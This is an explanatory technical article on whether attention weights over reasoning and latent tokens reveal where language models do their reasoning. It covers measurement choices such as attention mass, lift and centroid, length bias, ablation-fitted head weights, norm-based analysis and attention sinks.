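# Do Attention Patterns over Reasoning Tokens Show Where Language Models Do Their Reasoning?

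## Attention in transformers and the meaning of "reasoning computation"

A large language model is a neural network that produces text piece by piece, computing each new piece from all the text before it. Many current models write at length before they answer. For a maths problem, this text includes intermediate steps, false starts and checks. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) calls these systems reasoning language models and includes DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3 among its examples.

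Nearly all language models use attention, a mechanism that lets the network draw on earlier words while it processes the current one. At every point in the text, each attention unit assigns a weight to each word so far, and the weights add up to 1. Researchers can plot these weights over the written reasoning. High weights are easily read as showing where the model did its thinking, but how far that reading holds depends on what the weights measure.

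### From text to the next token

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer, the network design behind these models, for machine translation. A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, word fragments, digits or punctuation marks. The model looks up a vector (a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers) for each token and passes it through a stack of layers, 48 of them in the largest GPT-2 and 96 in GPT-3. Each layer adds to the vector and never replaces it. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the step from one layer to the next, for token $i$ at layer $\ell$, as

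$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $a$ is the output of the layer's attention heads and $m$ is that of its feed-forward network (MLP). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum the residual stream. Each token position has its own stream, and every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector at the newest position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, samples one token, appends it to the text and starts again. Each round of this process is called a decoding step.

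A layer's attention consists of several heads that work in parallel; the original transformer had eight per layer. At each position a head computes three short vectors from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the key at every position up to and including that one, converts the resulting scores into weights, and returns the weighted average of the values:

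$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values of all positions, one per row, and $d_k$ is the length of a key. Softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the row's total. The results are the attention weights, which lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1 in each row. Because of the exponential, a key that scores 3 points higher than another receives about 20 times as much weight. The model sets the scores for positions later than the current one to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of exactly zero, so a token can attend only to itself and earlier positions.

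Attention weights describe only part of what a head does. Elhage and colleagues show that the weights, which determine how much a head draws from each position, are mathematically separate from the two matrices that determine which features of the residual stream it moves and in what form. Two heads can therefore place the same weight of 0.6 on the same token and copy different information from it. A head's weights must also sum to one even when no token is useful to it, and much of that weight can land on attention sinks, tokens that receive heavy weight but contribute little information about the content.

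The word under a bright spot in an attention map can also mislead readers about what the head reads there. By the middle layers, the residual stream at a token such as "seven" contains information about the word plus whatever earlier heads brought in from other positions, so a head in layer 20 that attends to "seven" reads that mixture.

The feed-forward network applies the same function to each position separately. Attention, as Geva and colleagues note, is the only component that passes information between positions. A plot of attention weights doesn't show what the feed-forward networks compute, although these networks hold most of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In the standard proportions given in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), they hold two thirds of all parameters outside the embedding tables.

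Tokens cannot attend to later ones, so a token's keys and values never change once the model has computed them and stored them in the key-value cache. For each new token, attention then requires only that token's query, key and value and, in each head, one new row of weights over the stored keys. *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (2025) works out this saving term by term. The newest token enters at the first layer, and everything else the model has from the text so far reaches the current position through the cache.

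### Written reasoning and latent reasoning

A reasoning trace is the text a model writes between the question and its final answer, and each token in it is a reasoning token. Traces can run to hundreds or thousands of tokens (*Hold Onto That Thought*, 2025).

One pass through the network allows a fixed number of sequential steps, but a model can take more by writing tokens. Each written token becomes input to the first layer on the next pass, so a hundred-token trace chains a hundred passes together. *The Weight of Silence* (Kshirsagar, 2026) describes how the final vector, which may represent several plausible continuations, collapses into one token and loses the rest. That slightly overstates the loss, because the keys and values from the same pass stay in the cache for later tokens to read. But they only feed layers higher than the ones that produced them, so only the chosen token returns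 to the first layer.

Latent reasoning removes the word. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced Coconut, a method that feeds the last layer's vector straight back as the next input. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, give the general form:

$$h_t = F_\theta\big(E(x),\, e_{1:t}\big), \qquad e_{t+1} = g(h_t)$$

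$E(x)$ is the question as a sequence of vectors, $e_{1:t}$ are the latent inputs so far, $F_\theta$ is the transformer, and $h_t$ is its final vector at the last position. In Coconut, $g$ is the identity, so the next input is $h_t$. Other models use a small learned transformation for $g$. After some number of these steps, the model goes back to producing words.

Each such position is a latent token. Like any other token, it has keys and values in every layer and later positions attend to it, so researchers can collect the same attention weights. However, there is no word at the position to suggest what it is for. Models need special training to use latent tokens. Coconut trains on worked solutions, replacing their written steps with latent tokens one step at a time. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) describes CODI as training one model to reason both with and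 without written steps, while pulling its internal state just before the answer without written steps towards the corresponding state with them.

### Nearly equal arithmetic for every token

Researchers often describe attention as a way of allocating computation. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, study models that drive cars and control robots, and measure what share of attention falls on the camera image, the prompt and the text generated so far. They first use these shares to characterise how the model "allocates computational focus", then more cautiously call them descriptive indicators. The caution is right, because "allocating computation" could mean distributing arithmetic operations, drawing on information, or doing the steps on which the answer depends, and attention weights do not distribute arithmetic operations.

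Lee, Han and Kim (2026), in *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes*, estimate the number of operations for one token, with $L$ tokens of context, as

$$f(L) = 2N_{\text{active}} + 4\,n_{\text{layers}}\,n_{\text{heads}}\,d_{\text{head}}\,L$$

The first term counts one multiplication and one addition for each active parameter. Mixture-of-experts models route each token through only some of their parameters, so only those count as active. The second term counts the computation for attention, where each head multiplies and adds across the elements of one key and one value for every token in the context. An earlier version of the estimate, from Kaplan and colleagues, has an attention term half that size. They left it out of their estimates of training compute because it hardly mattered with contexts of 1,024 tokens.

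In an illustrative model with 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and heads with a combined width of 4,096, the parameter term is 16 billion operations per token, whether the next token is "the" or the last digit of a hard product. Attention adds about half a billion operations per token at 1,000 tokens of context, 5 billion at 10,000, and as many as the parameter term at around 30,000.

How soon attention dominates a model's computation depends on what one counts. *Kinetics* (2025) converts memory traffic into equivalent operations and finds that attention outweighs the parameters by a factor of 10 to 1,000 once a model has generated more than 4,096 tokens. *InftyThink* (2025) counts only arithmetic and finds that the feed-forward networks account for the largest share in larger models until the text becomes extremely long. By either measure, the computation for attention grows with the number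 of stored tokens and does not depend on the attention weights. A head multiplies its query by every stored key to compute the weights, then multiplies every value by its weight, whether that weight is 0.7 or 0.0001. The arithmetic at an earlier token finished when the model processed that token, and attending to it later adds no arithmetic at that position.

Hao and colleagues regard this evenness as a defect. They argue that most tokens in a trace serve fluency while a few require difficult planning, yet the model uses nearly the same amount of compute for each. If so, we can't identify the difficult tokens by how much compute the model uses for them either.

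Some designs do use more computation on some tokens than on others. A looped language model sends each token through the same block of layers several times, so 12 layers run four times give a depth of 48 layers. *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs* (2026) explains that Ouro, a released model of this kind, has a learned gate that, after each round, estimates the probability of stopping there. *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026) reports that Ouro and another looped model, Huginn, were more accurate on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, when easy tokens could stop early than when every token got the same number of rounds. This held at every average depth.

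The savings can be smaller than predicted, though. Wu, Heo and Tan (2026), in *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, trained a 370-million-parameter model with a cap of eight rounds. Its stopping mechanism predicted an average of 3.7 rounds per token, but under the usual stopping rule tokens ran for 7.8. A different training loss reduced the actual average to 2.8, but the hardware still ran 4.4 rounds in batches of 32 sequences, because processing continued until the slowest token finished. In looped models, then, counting rounds shows where the computation went, without using attention weights.

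### Producing, reading and depending

If attention does not allocate computation among tokens, a claim about where a model "does its reasoning" must mean something else. It may be a claim about where the model produces a result, where later tokens read that result, or whether the answer depends on it. One of these claims can easily be true when another is false.

Suppose a question describes seven crates of 12 bottles, 5 of which break, and the model writes "12 × 7 = 84, and with 5 broken that leaves 79". Count each number, word and sign as one token. The pass at the equals sign outputs 84, so the multiplication must have taken place there or earlier, perhaps at the 7, where both factors are already available. The model then takes 84 as input and computes keys and values for it. Seven tokens later, at "leaves", the model has to output 79, and some attention head there places, say, half its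 weight on 84.

A heat map of that head highlights 84, which accurately shows where the head reads from but not where the model does the arithmetic. The multiplication happened at least one position before 84, and the subtraction may well happen at "leaves", in the layers above the head. The heat map also doesn't show whether 79 depends on the written 84. The question is in the cache too, so the model may have recomputed the product from the 7 and the 12, or may have computed 79 before writing any of the trace. One could test this by changing 84 to 94 and letting the model continue. If it then writes 89, the answer depends on the written product. If it still writes 79, the model got the answer another way.

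Geva and colleagues did a similar analysis of how models recall facts, rather than compute sums. Given "Beats Music is owned by", for example, the model should continue with "Apple". They found that in GPT-2 and GPT-J, the early feed-forward layers add related facts to the vector at the subject's last token, until close to half of the 50 tokens it most strongly encodes relate to the subject. The attention weights don't show this step. In the middle and upper layers, attention then carries information from the subject to the final position. When they blocked this transfer, the probability of the predicted word fell by up to 60%.

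Their results also indicate that an attention head can do part of the computation as it reads. In about 70% of predictions, attention layers extracted the right attribute from the subject's vector, and the heads responsible often had subject–attribute pairs encoded in their own parameters. A head's attention weights still show only where it read, not what it did with the information.

### Interventions

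Researchers get attention weights by observing a model as it runs. To show what the output depends on, they have to change something and see whether the output changes. Aswal and colleagues describe this as the difference between information an observer can find in a model's internal states and information the model uses.

Attention knockout blocks chosen positions from attending to others. The experimenter sets the relevant scores to minus infinity before the softmax, at some range of layers, and measures the change in the output. Geva and colleagues stress that this tests where critical information travels, not where it is located. Information can still get around the block, because if "leaves" can't attend to 84, it can still attend to "and" or "broken", which may have already copied information from 84. Softmax also redistributes the blocked weight over the remaining positions.

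Activation patching copies internal vectors from one run into another. Typically the experimenter runs the model on a clean prompt, then on a corrupted prompt with a different answer, then on the corrupted prompt again with the clean vectors restored at one site. If the clean answer returns, that site carries information the answer depends on. The method can distinguish information the model uses from information that is only present. In a small CODI model, Liang and Pan could decode an intermediate value at all six latent positions, but patching the later ones did not restore any answers.

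In a removal experiment, researchers delete reasoning tokens or latent tokens and have the model answer without them. Deletion also shortens the sequence, so a careful experiment includes a version padded back to the original length. The result also depends on what replaces the tokens. In a chess model with latent tokens, Kshirsagar found that replacing them with random noise changed nothing, removing them did mild harm, and replacing them with all-zero vectors made legal play collapse. Networks often have several routes to the same output, so, as Aswal and colleagues point out, a model that performs well without its latent tokens may still have used them when they were there.

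Resampling does not change the model's internals. The experimenter regenerates the trace many times from a chosen sentence onwards and compares the final answers to see how much that sentence affects them. A cruder test is to replace the trace with a wrong one. Lin and colleagues did this with a model that reasons in words before it acts. They kept the camera image the same, and the model's navigation score (F1, which combines precision and recall) fell from 72.14% to 11.84%. This drop is their evidence that the decision depends on the trace, which the attention shares could not have shown.

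## How attention on reasoning tokens is measured

A model with 32 layers of 32 heads computes 1,024 attention weights for every pair of tokens in which the later one can attend to the earlier, or about 500 million weights for a text of 1,000 tokens. To reduce these weights to a statement such as "the answer puts 60% of its attention on the reasoning", a researcher has to decide which tokens, layers and heads to include and how to combine them. Two researchers who make different but reasonable decisions can rank the same segments of a text in opposite orders.

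### Recording the weights

Fast implementations of attention often return a head's output without the attention weights, so getting the weights takes extra work. *OmniTrace* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) records them while the model writes, to trace each sentence of an answer back to the passages, images or single seconds of audio or video it came from. At every decoding step, the method recomputes only the newest token's row of weights, in the last third of the layers. This needs little memory because it never has to build the full table of weights for all pairs of tokens.

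Researchers can instead measure attention by replaying a finished text through the model. Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, showed models a series of letters, one per turn, and asked which of two target letters had appeared more often. To see what a model attended to while it reasoned, they saved the reasoning trace and ran the whole text through the model again, this time storing the attention weights. One pass is enough for all positions, because no token's attention depends on later tokens.

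Rounding can make a replay differ from the original run, though the two would match in exact arithmetic. Yan and colleagues had their models always write the most probable token, then checked how often a replay gave that same token the highest probability. It did so at 97–98% of positions for MiniCPM-o 4.5 and 81–88% for Qwen2.5-Omni. They attribute the gap to low-precision arithmetic during generation. A replayed attention map can therefore describe a slightly different computation from the one that produced the trace.

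### Choosing tokens, layers and heads

Each row of attention weights belongs to a query position, the position that is attending to others. Researchers who want to know what the answer draws on usually take rows from the answer. *From Reasoning to Answer*, a study of smaller models trained to reason like DeepSeek-R1, averages over all answer tokens. *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps each answer token separate to follow changes from one to the next. *MUX* (Suleymanzade, Gozeten and colleagues, 2026), which trains models to use latent tokens, takes rows from five positions just before the answer: an end marker, the three words "The answer is" and the colon. *Thought Anchors* (2025) takes rows from the reasoning trace instead and measures how much attention each sentence receives from later ones.

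It is easy to read the row one position too late. In the example of the crates and bottles, the attention used to predict 79 is in the row at "leaves", because the row at 79 is used to predict the token after it.

The studies differ as much in their layers and heads:

| Study | Query positions | Layers and heads |
|---|---|---|
| *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) | all answer tokens, averaged | average of all heads in all layers |
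| Suleymanzade and colleagues | five tokens leading into the answer | last layer |
| Chen and colleagues | each answer token separately | middle-to-late layers |
| Xue and colleagues | last position before the answer | heads that attend most to the letters, from five layers |
| Yan and colleagues | all tokens of an answer sentence | average of all heads in the last third of the layers |
| *Thought Anchors* | sentences at least four further on | each head separately |

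### Attention mass, lift and centroid

Let $A_{t,j}^{(\ell,h)}$ be the weight that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to position $j$ when the query is at position $t$. Averaging over a chosen set of heads $\mathcal{H}$ gives

$$a_t(j) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{(\ell,h)\in\mathcal{H}} A_{t,j}^{(\ell,h)}$$

Each head's weights sum to 1, so these averages do too. The attention mass on a segment $S$, such as the reasoning trace, is the sum over its positions, averaged over the chosen query positions $Q$:

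$$M(S) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{t\in Q}\;\sum_{j\in S} a_t(j)$$

Yan and colleagues sum attention over query positions instead of averaging it, which leaves the ranking of segments unchanged. The attention mass on two sentences together is the sum of their separate masses.

Attention lift compares the mass with the segment's size. Suleymanzade and colleagues define it for $K$ latent tokens among $N$ preceding tokens:

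$$\text{lift}(S) = \frac{M(S)}{K/N}$$

The denominator is the attention mass the segment would get if the model attended to all $N$ tokens equally. A lift of 1 means the segment gets that much attention, and a lift of 2 means it gets twice as much.

The attention centroid describes where in the trace the attention falls. For a trace of $T$ tokens, Chen and colleagues compute, for each answer token $t$,

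$$c_t = \sum_{j=1}^{T}\frac{j}{T}\cdot\frac{a_t(j)}{\sum_{k=1}^{T}a_t(k)}$$

Here $j$ counts positions within the trace, so a centroid near 0 means the answer token attends mostly to the beginning and a centroid of 1 means it attends to the end. Because the centroid is an average, it can fall where there is no attention. Suppose an answer token gives 0.30 of its attention to a reasoning token nine tenths of the way through the trace, 0.10 to one at the one-tenth mark, and none to the other reasoning tokens. Its centroid is (0.30 × 0.9 + 0.10 × 0.1) / 0.40 = 0.70, although the reasoning token at that position receives no attention. Attention spread evenly over the trace gives a centroid of about 0.5, and so does attention split equally between the two ends. Chen and colleagues plot heat maps next to their centroids, which helps readers distinguish such cases.

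### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A model receives a question of 194 tokens, runs six latent steps and then writes a trace of 800 tokens. At the position that produces the answer, 1,000 tokens are available, and the chosen heads divide their attention like this:

| Segment | Tokens | Share of tokens | Mass | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 194 | 0.194 | 0.37 | 1.9 |
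| Latent tokens | 6 | 0.006 | 0.03 | 5.0 |
| Written trace | 800 | 0.800 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

The written trace ranks first by mass and the latent tokens rank last, with a twentieth of the trace's attention. The ranking by lift is the reverse. Both calculations are correct, but mass measures how much of the head's output comes from a segment's positions (before accounting for the size of the values there), while lift measures whether an average token in the segment gets more attention than an average token elsewhere. A paper that reports only one of them can make either segment look like the main site of the reasoning, depending on which it reports.

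Now suppose that 0.30 of the question's 0.37 goes to the very first token, an attention sink. If the researcher excludes this token and rescales the other weights to sum to 1, the trace has a mass of 0.60 / 0.70 = 0.86 and makes up 800 of 999 tokens. Excluding that one token raises the trace's lift from 0.75 to 1.07, so the trace goes from getting less than its share of attention to getting more. *From Reasoning to Answer* reports that the sink persists in models trained to reason in this way, so this problem arises in practice. The definition in *MUX* includes sinks, and the average lifts there are below 1 for both models it compares. Without knowing the sink's share, we can't tell whether the latent tokens get less attention than ordinary tokens or whether the sink is taking attention from all of them.

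Lift also depends on the query position. For CODI, one of these two models, average lift is 0.54 over the five positions but 0.30 at the colon alone.

The result also depends on how researchers average over problems. Suppose reasoning makes up half the tokens in one problem and gets half the attention, while in another it makes up 1% of the tokens and gets 5% of the attention. The lifts are 1 and 5, so the average lift is 3. Dividing the average share of attention by the average share of tokens instead gives 0.275 / 0.255, or about 1.1. Researchers who average lifts should also show how the lifts vary between problems, because a few short reasoning segments can produce most of the effect.

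### Length bias

In the worked example, a head that gives every token the same weight would put 80% of its attention on the written trace, because 80% of the tokens are there. Real heads are not this even, but the closer a head is to uniform, the more its attention mass measures segment length. The longest segment then gets the most attention, and in a reasoning model that is usually the trace.

The same bias can produce a trend over time. After a question of 100 tokens, a head that spreads its attention evenly puts half of it on the trace once the model has written 100 reasoning tokens, and nine tenths after 900. A plot of the trace's share of attention against decoding steps would rise even though the head spreads its attention evenly throughout.

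Lift removes this effect, since the even head has a lift of 1 on every segment. But lift has its own bias, because mass can't exceed 1 and so lift can't exceed $N/K$. The 800-token trace could reach at most 1.25, even if it received all the attention, while the six latent tokens could reach 167. The lift of a long trace is therefore hard to compare fairly with that of a handful of latent tokens. Two short segments of similar length are much easier to compare.

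Yan and colleagues compared both biases with the effects of hiding parts of the input. Each of their document questions came with 15 quotes, about ten of them text passages of a few dozen tokens and the rest images of hundreds of tokens each. The attention mass on a quote had a rank correlation of 0.51 with its size (0 means no relation and 1 means the same order). When they hid each quote in turn and measured the drop in the probability of the answer, that drop had a correlation of only 0.09 with the quote's size, so larger quotes got more attention but didn't affect the answer much more.

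Dividing each quote's mass by its number of tokens overcorrected for length, with a correlation of −0.60. This division ranks the quotes in the same order as lift, because $N$ is the same for all of them. It ranked short passages first and almost never put an image first. On two of the three models tested, hiding its top-ranked quotes damaged the answer less than hiding the quotes with the most mass. On the third, MiniCPM-o 4.5, it did better than mass for single sentences, so neither measure is right for every model.

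Their comparison of images with text shows that a segment with a lift well below 1 can still account for much of what the answer depends on. Images made up 74% of the source tokens and received 47% of the attention on the sources, a lift of 0.64 counting only the sources. In the hiding experiments, images accounted for 47–48% of the measured effect, about the same as their share of the attention mass.

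*Thought Anchors* averages attention over all pairs of tokens between two sentences. A sum would favour long sentences, but the average is again attention mass per token, so it may favour short ones.

How the text is divided into segments also affects the results. When Yan and colleagues joined one-second units of video into two-second units and again selected the top fifth of the clip, the old and new selections shared 60% of the time that either covered. With four-second units they shared 50%, while random selections would have shared about 15%. Yan and colleagues conclude that researchers should fix the unit length and report it. The same advice would apply to dividing a reasoning trace into sentences or longer steps.

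### Summed weights against the single highest weight

A common way to simplify attention is to link each generated token to the position with the highest weight and count these links as votes. This works if the evidence consists of a few tokens, but fails when attention is spread thinly over many positions. For example, if a second of video covers 300 positions with a weight of 0.001 each, it receives 30% of the attention, but a single word with a weight of 0.05 gets the vote.

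Yan and colleagues compared the two methods on 1,000 questions about videos in which people had marked the relevant stretches. They scored each ranking by its AUROC, the probability that it places a marked second above an unmarked one, where 0.5 is chance. Votes scored 0.50–0.52 in every layer, while attention mass reached 0.60. When votes could go to any part of the prompt, about 98% went to the text of the question. Even an AUROC of 0.60 is modest, and it measures agreement with people, who may not mark what the model depends on.

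They therefore also tested dependence directly by replacing the highest-ranked units with black frames, silence or blank tokens. They measured how much more the log-probability of the model's own answer fell than when they hid the same number of random units. They call this difference "lift", but it is unrelated to attention lift. On audio, a refined version of voting did about as well as mass on Qwen2.5-Omni, the model they had developed it for. On MiniCPM-o 4.5, it lost 86% of the effect.

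These experiments concern attention to inputs, so their numbers don't apply directly to reasoning traces, but the same arithmetic does. In the worked example, the average reasoning token has a weight of 0.00075. Unless one reasoning token is weighted far above that average, the sink at the first token would get the vote with its weight of 0.30, and the trace would get none, despite receiving 60% of the attention.

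### Layers and heads

Measuring attention in only the last layer is convenient, but it can miss units that matter to the answer. In the same hiding test on audio, Yan and colleagues used attention from the last layer alone instead of the last third of the layers. The extra fall in log-probability shrank from 0.069 to 0.048 on Qwen2.5-Omni, from 0.143 to 0.091 on MiniCPM-o 4.5 and from 0.112 to 0.045 on the larger Qwen3-Omni. The units with the most attention in the last layer were, on average, less important to the answer than those with the most attention in the last third.

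Averaging over heads can hide the one head that matters. If one head out of 32 puts 0.90 of its attention on the "84" in the crates example and the other 31 each put 0.01 on it, the average is 0.038, which is lower than the average for a comma that gets 0.05 from every head.

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, show that heads can attend to very different parts of the same text. They gave the model Phi-3.5-mini a report of an American football game and asked for the length of a kicker's shortest field goal. One head in layer 19 attended strongly to all three of the kicker's distances (27, 21 and 25 yards). Two other heads attended to parts of the report with no obvious connection to the question. Averaging over all heads mixes these patterns together, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues consider the average an unreliable guide to what influences a model's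 output.

One remedy is to select heads. Xue and colleagues ranked heads by how much they attend to the original letters and kept the smallest set that accounted for 90% of that attention. They chose the heads on one half of the trials and analysed the other half, so that chance patterns in the analysed trials could not influence the selection. Some circularity remains, because heads selected for attending to the letters will attend to them, so how much they attend to them is no longer a finding. Xue and colleagues interpret how the heads divide their attention between early and late letters, which is still a finding.

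A researcher can also weight attention by its effect on the output. *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks* (2026) combines each attention weight with a gradient, which estimates how much a small change in that weight would change the probability of the token the model wrote. It then takes absolute values, averages over heads and adds up the results by reasoning step. Taking absolute values keeps positive and negative influences within a step from cancelling out, but it also hides which influences made the token more likely. A gradient describes only very small changes, so it doesn't replace an experiment that removes a step.

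### Renormalising within the trace

The centroid formula divides by the total attention on the trace. This makes answer tokens comparable even when their total attention on the trace differs widely, but it also hides that difference. An answer token with 80% of its attention on the trace can have the same centroid and profile as one with 2%. If most tokens in a plot are like the second, the plot describes only a small fraction of the attention.

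That remainder can be small. In a version of the letter experiment where models played several games in a row, the letters of the current game received only about 4% of the attention at the answer, averaged over all heads in the recorded layers. A profile that rescales attention over the letters would look the same whether they received 4% or 90%. Xue and colleagues therefore also show absolute shares for selected trials, including those for the counts written in the trace.

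Chen and colleagues compute their centroid from renormalised weights, so every answer token counts equally. To find the reasoning tokens that receive the most attention overall, they sum the raw weights, so answer tokens that attend more to the trace count for more. A reasoning token can rank high under one kind of weight and low under the other.

### Fitting head weights to ablations

All the methods so far need someone to decide in advance how much each head should count. Cohen-Wang and colleagues instead learn this from removal experiments, also called ablations. Their method, AT2, gives a segment $S$ the score

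$$w(S) = \sum_{\ell,h}\theta_{\ell h}\,M_{\ell h}(S)$$

where $M_{\ell h}(S)$ is the attention mass on the segment from one head, and $\theta_{\ell h}$ is a number that says how far to rely on that head. To find these numbers, they remove random sets of segments from example texts, record how the probability of the model's response changes, and fit $\theta$ so that the scores predict the changes. This is expensive, but they only do it once per model. Afterwards, a new text requires no ablations. One of their applications treats the sentences of a reasoning trace as the segments and asks which of them influenced the final response.

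Yan and colleagues fitted head weights in the same way for their models, with 32 random ablations per training question. On new questions, they correlated the scores with the measured effects of hiding parts of the input:

| Model and input | Equal weights, last third of layers | Fitted weights, all layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni, video | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, audio | 0.58 | 0.61 |
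| Qwen2.5-Omni, documents | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5, video | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5, audio | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5, documents | 0.52 | 0.94 |

They had chosen the last third of the layers by testing on Qwen2.5-Omni, where fitting the weights hardly helped. Fitting helped a great deal on MiniCPM-o 4.5, where only about a fifth of the fitted weight lay in those layers, so the layers chosen for the first model were mostly the wrong ones for the second. The fitted weights also removed most of the length bias in Qwen2.5-Omni, reducing the correlation between a quote's score and its length from 0.51 to 0.08.

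The good predictions depend as much on the ablations as on the attention. A fitted score predicts the effect of removing a segment, and it can differ considerably from an attention heat map. On Qwen2.5-Omni, about half of the heads have negative fitted weights, so a segment's score falls as those heads attend to it more.

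## Why a large attention weight may carry little information

Attention mass, lift and the attention centroid all count a weight of 0.3 as three times a weight of 0.1. But a head adds weighted vectors to the residual stream, so a large weight on a very short vector adds almost nothing.

### Weights and the vectors they multiply

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write a head's output at position $i$ as

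$$y_i = \sum_{j} \alpha_{i,j}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)\,W^O$$

Here $\alpha_{i,j}$ is the attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$, $x_j$ is the vector entering the layer at position $j$, and $f$ applies the head's value and output matrices, which determine what the head copies. They proposed measuring the length of each whole term, $\|\alpha f(x)\|$, instead of $\alpha$ alone, and called this norm-based analysis.

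In the crates example, suppose a head at "leaves" assigns an attention weight of 0.8 to the first token of the text and 0.2 to the written 84. In two dimensions, let $f$ be (0.1, 0) for the first token and (0, 2) for 84. Multiplying by the weights gives contributions of (0.08, 0) and (0, 0.4). The first token has four times the weight of 84 but contributes a vector one fifth as long.

Something similar happens in BERT, an earlier language model that marks the end of each text segment with a separator token. Other researchers had found that BERT's heads give this token very large weights, yet changing those weights hardly affected the model's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues ran 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs through BERT and found a likely reason. The separator's transformed vectors were short, and they tended to be shortest where the weights were highest (a rank correlation of −0.69,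 compared with −0.06 for ordinary words). When the researchers multiplied each weight by the length of its vector, the separator's contribution was generally small.

The length of a token's contribution vector can also mislead. If two tokens contribute (0.3, 0) and (−0.3, 0), each contribution looks substantial, but they cancel and the head adds nothing. A long vector may also point in a direction that no later layer uses. Norms are therefore more useful for ruling tokens out than for identifying the ones the answer depends on.

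An attention head can look active but have little effect on the model's output. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, compared 12 ways to identify such heads in 14 models. They set the outputs of the suspected heads to zero and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. On average, they could zero more than 12% of heads, chosen separately for each input, and keep accuracy within 1% of the original. For most models, the best method was to compare the length of each head's output vector with those of other heads in its layer. Searching only for heads with a high weight on the first token would have missed more than 7% of the inactive heads, because a head can also be inactive when it spreads its attention over several tokens with short value vectors.

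### Attention sinks

Attention sinks are the most common case of a large attention weight with a small contribution. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that the first token gets the highest weight in 98% of heads in Llama and similar models.

A head's attention weights must sum to 1 even when no token is useful to it. One influential explanation is that training can give one token a value vector close to zero and send the surplus weight there, so that the head adds almost nothing. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) gives the example of a head in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token. Similarly, a head in Llama 2-7B is active on computer code and dormant on Wikipedia text.

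Ran-Milo also proved that a softmax model can't do some tasks without an attention sink. In the task he analysed, the model must output the average of the earlier tokens when a trigger token appears, and zero everywhere else. It can't get the zeros by shrinking the value vectors of ordinary tokens, because it needs those vectors for the average. A one-layer model that makes almost no error must therefore put nearly all its attention weight on the first token wherever there is no trigger. For deeper models, the proof guarantees a sink in at least one layer, at one or more positions. If ReLU replaces softmax, all the weights can be zero, so a model can do the task without a sink.

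Experiments on larger models also suggest that the sum-to-one rule helps cause attention sinks. In one experiment described by Su and colleagues, adding 1 to the softmax denominator, which lets the weights sum to less than 1, cut attention on the first token from 65% to 3.3%. In another, a learned gate that can shrink a head's output cut it from 46.7% to 4.8%. In *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) did not reproduce the gate's effect in models of about a million parameters, but changing only the training objective removed almost all of the sink in those models. Models that small are weak evidence about large ones. Still, the result is consistent with Ran-Milo's proof that particular tasks require a sink, since the proof does not show that softmax always produces one.

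Su and colleagues also cover accounts in which sinks have a more useful role. In one, a sink adds nearly the same vector at every position and for every input, so the rest of the network can use it as a constant. When researchers trained a GPT-2 model with an explicit constant of this kind, its sinks disappeared. In another, sinks limit how far information spreads between positions, which keeps the tokens' vectors from becoming too alike. In a third, the sink is a fixed reference point around which the model arranges its other vectors, though the evidence for this is mostly correlational. If any of these is right, the model may need its sinks, but a sink's large weight still doesn't show that the model is using the content of that token.

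Some researchers, however, think certain sinks do carry content. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) cites work on image models in which sink tokens gather information about the whole picture. A heavily attended token in a reasoning trace could therefore be nearly empty or a useful summary, and we can't tell which from its weight alone.

*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traces how the smallest GPT-2 forms a sink. This model adds a learned position vector to each token's vector. The first layer's feed-forward network turns the vector for position 1 into one with a few extremely large values, which carry through into that position's keys. Every query contains the same constant part, which lines up with these keys. Later positions therefore give the first position a high attention score whatever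 word is there.

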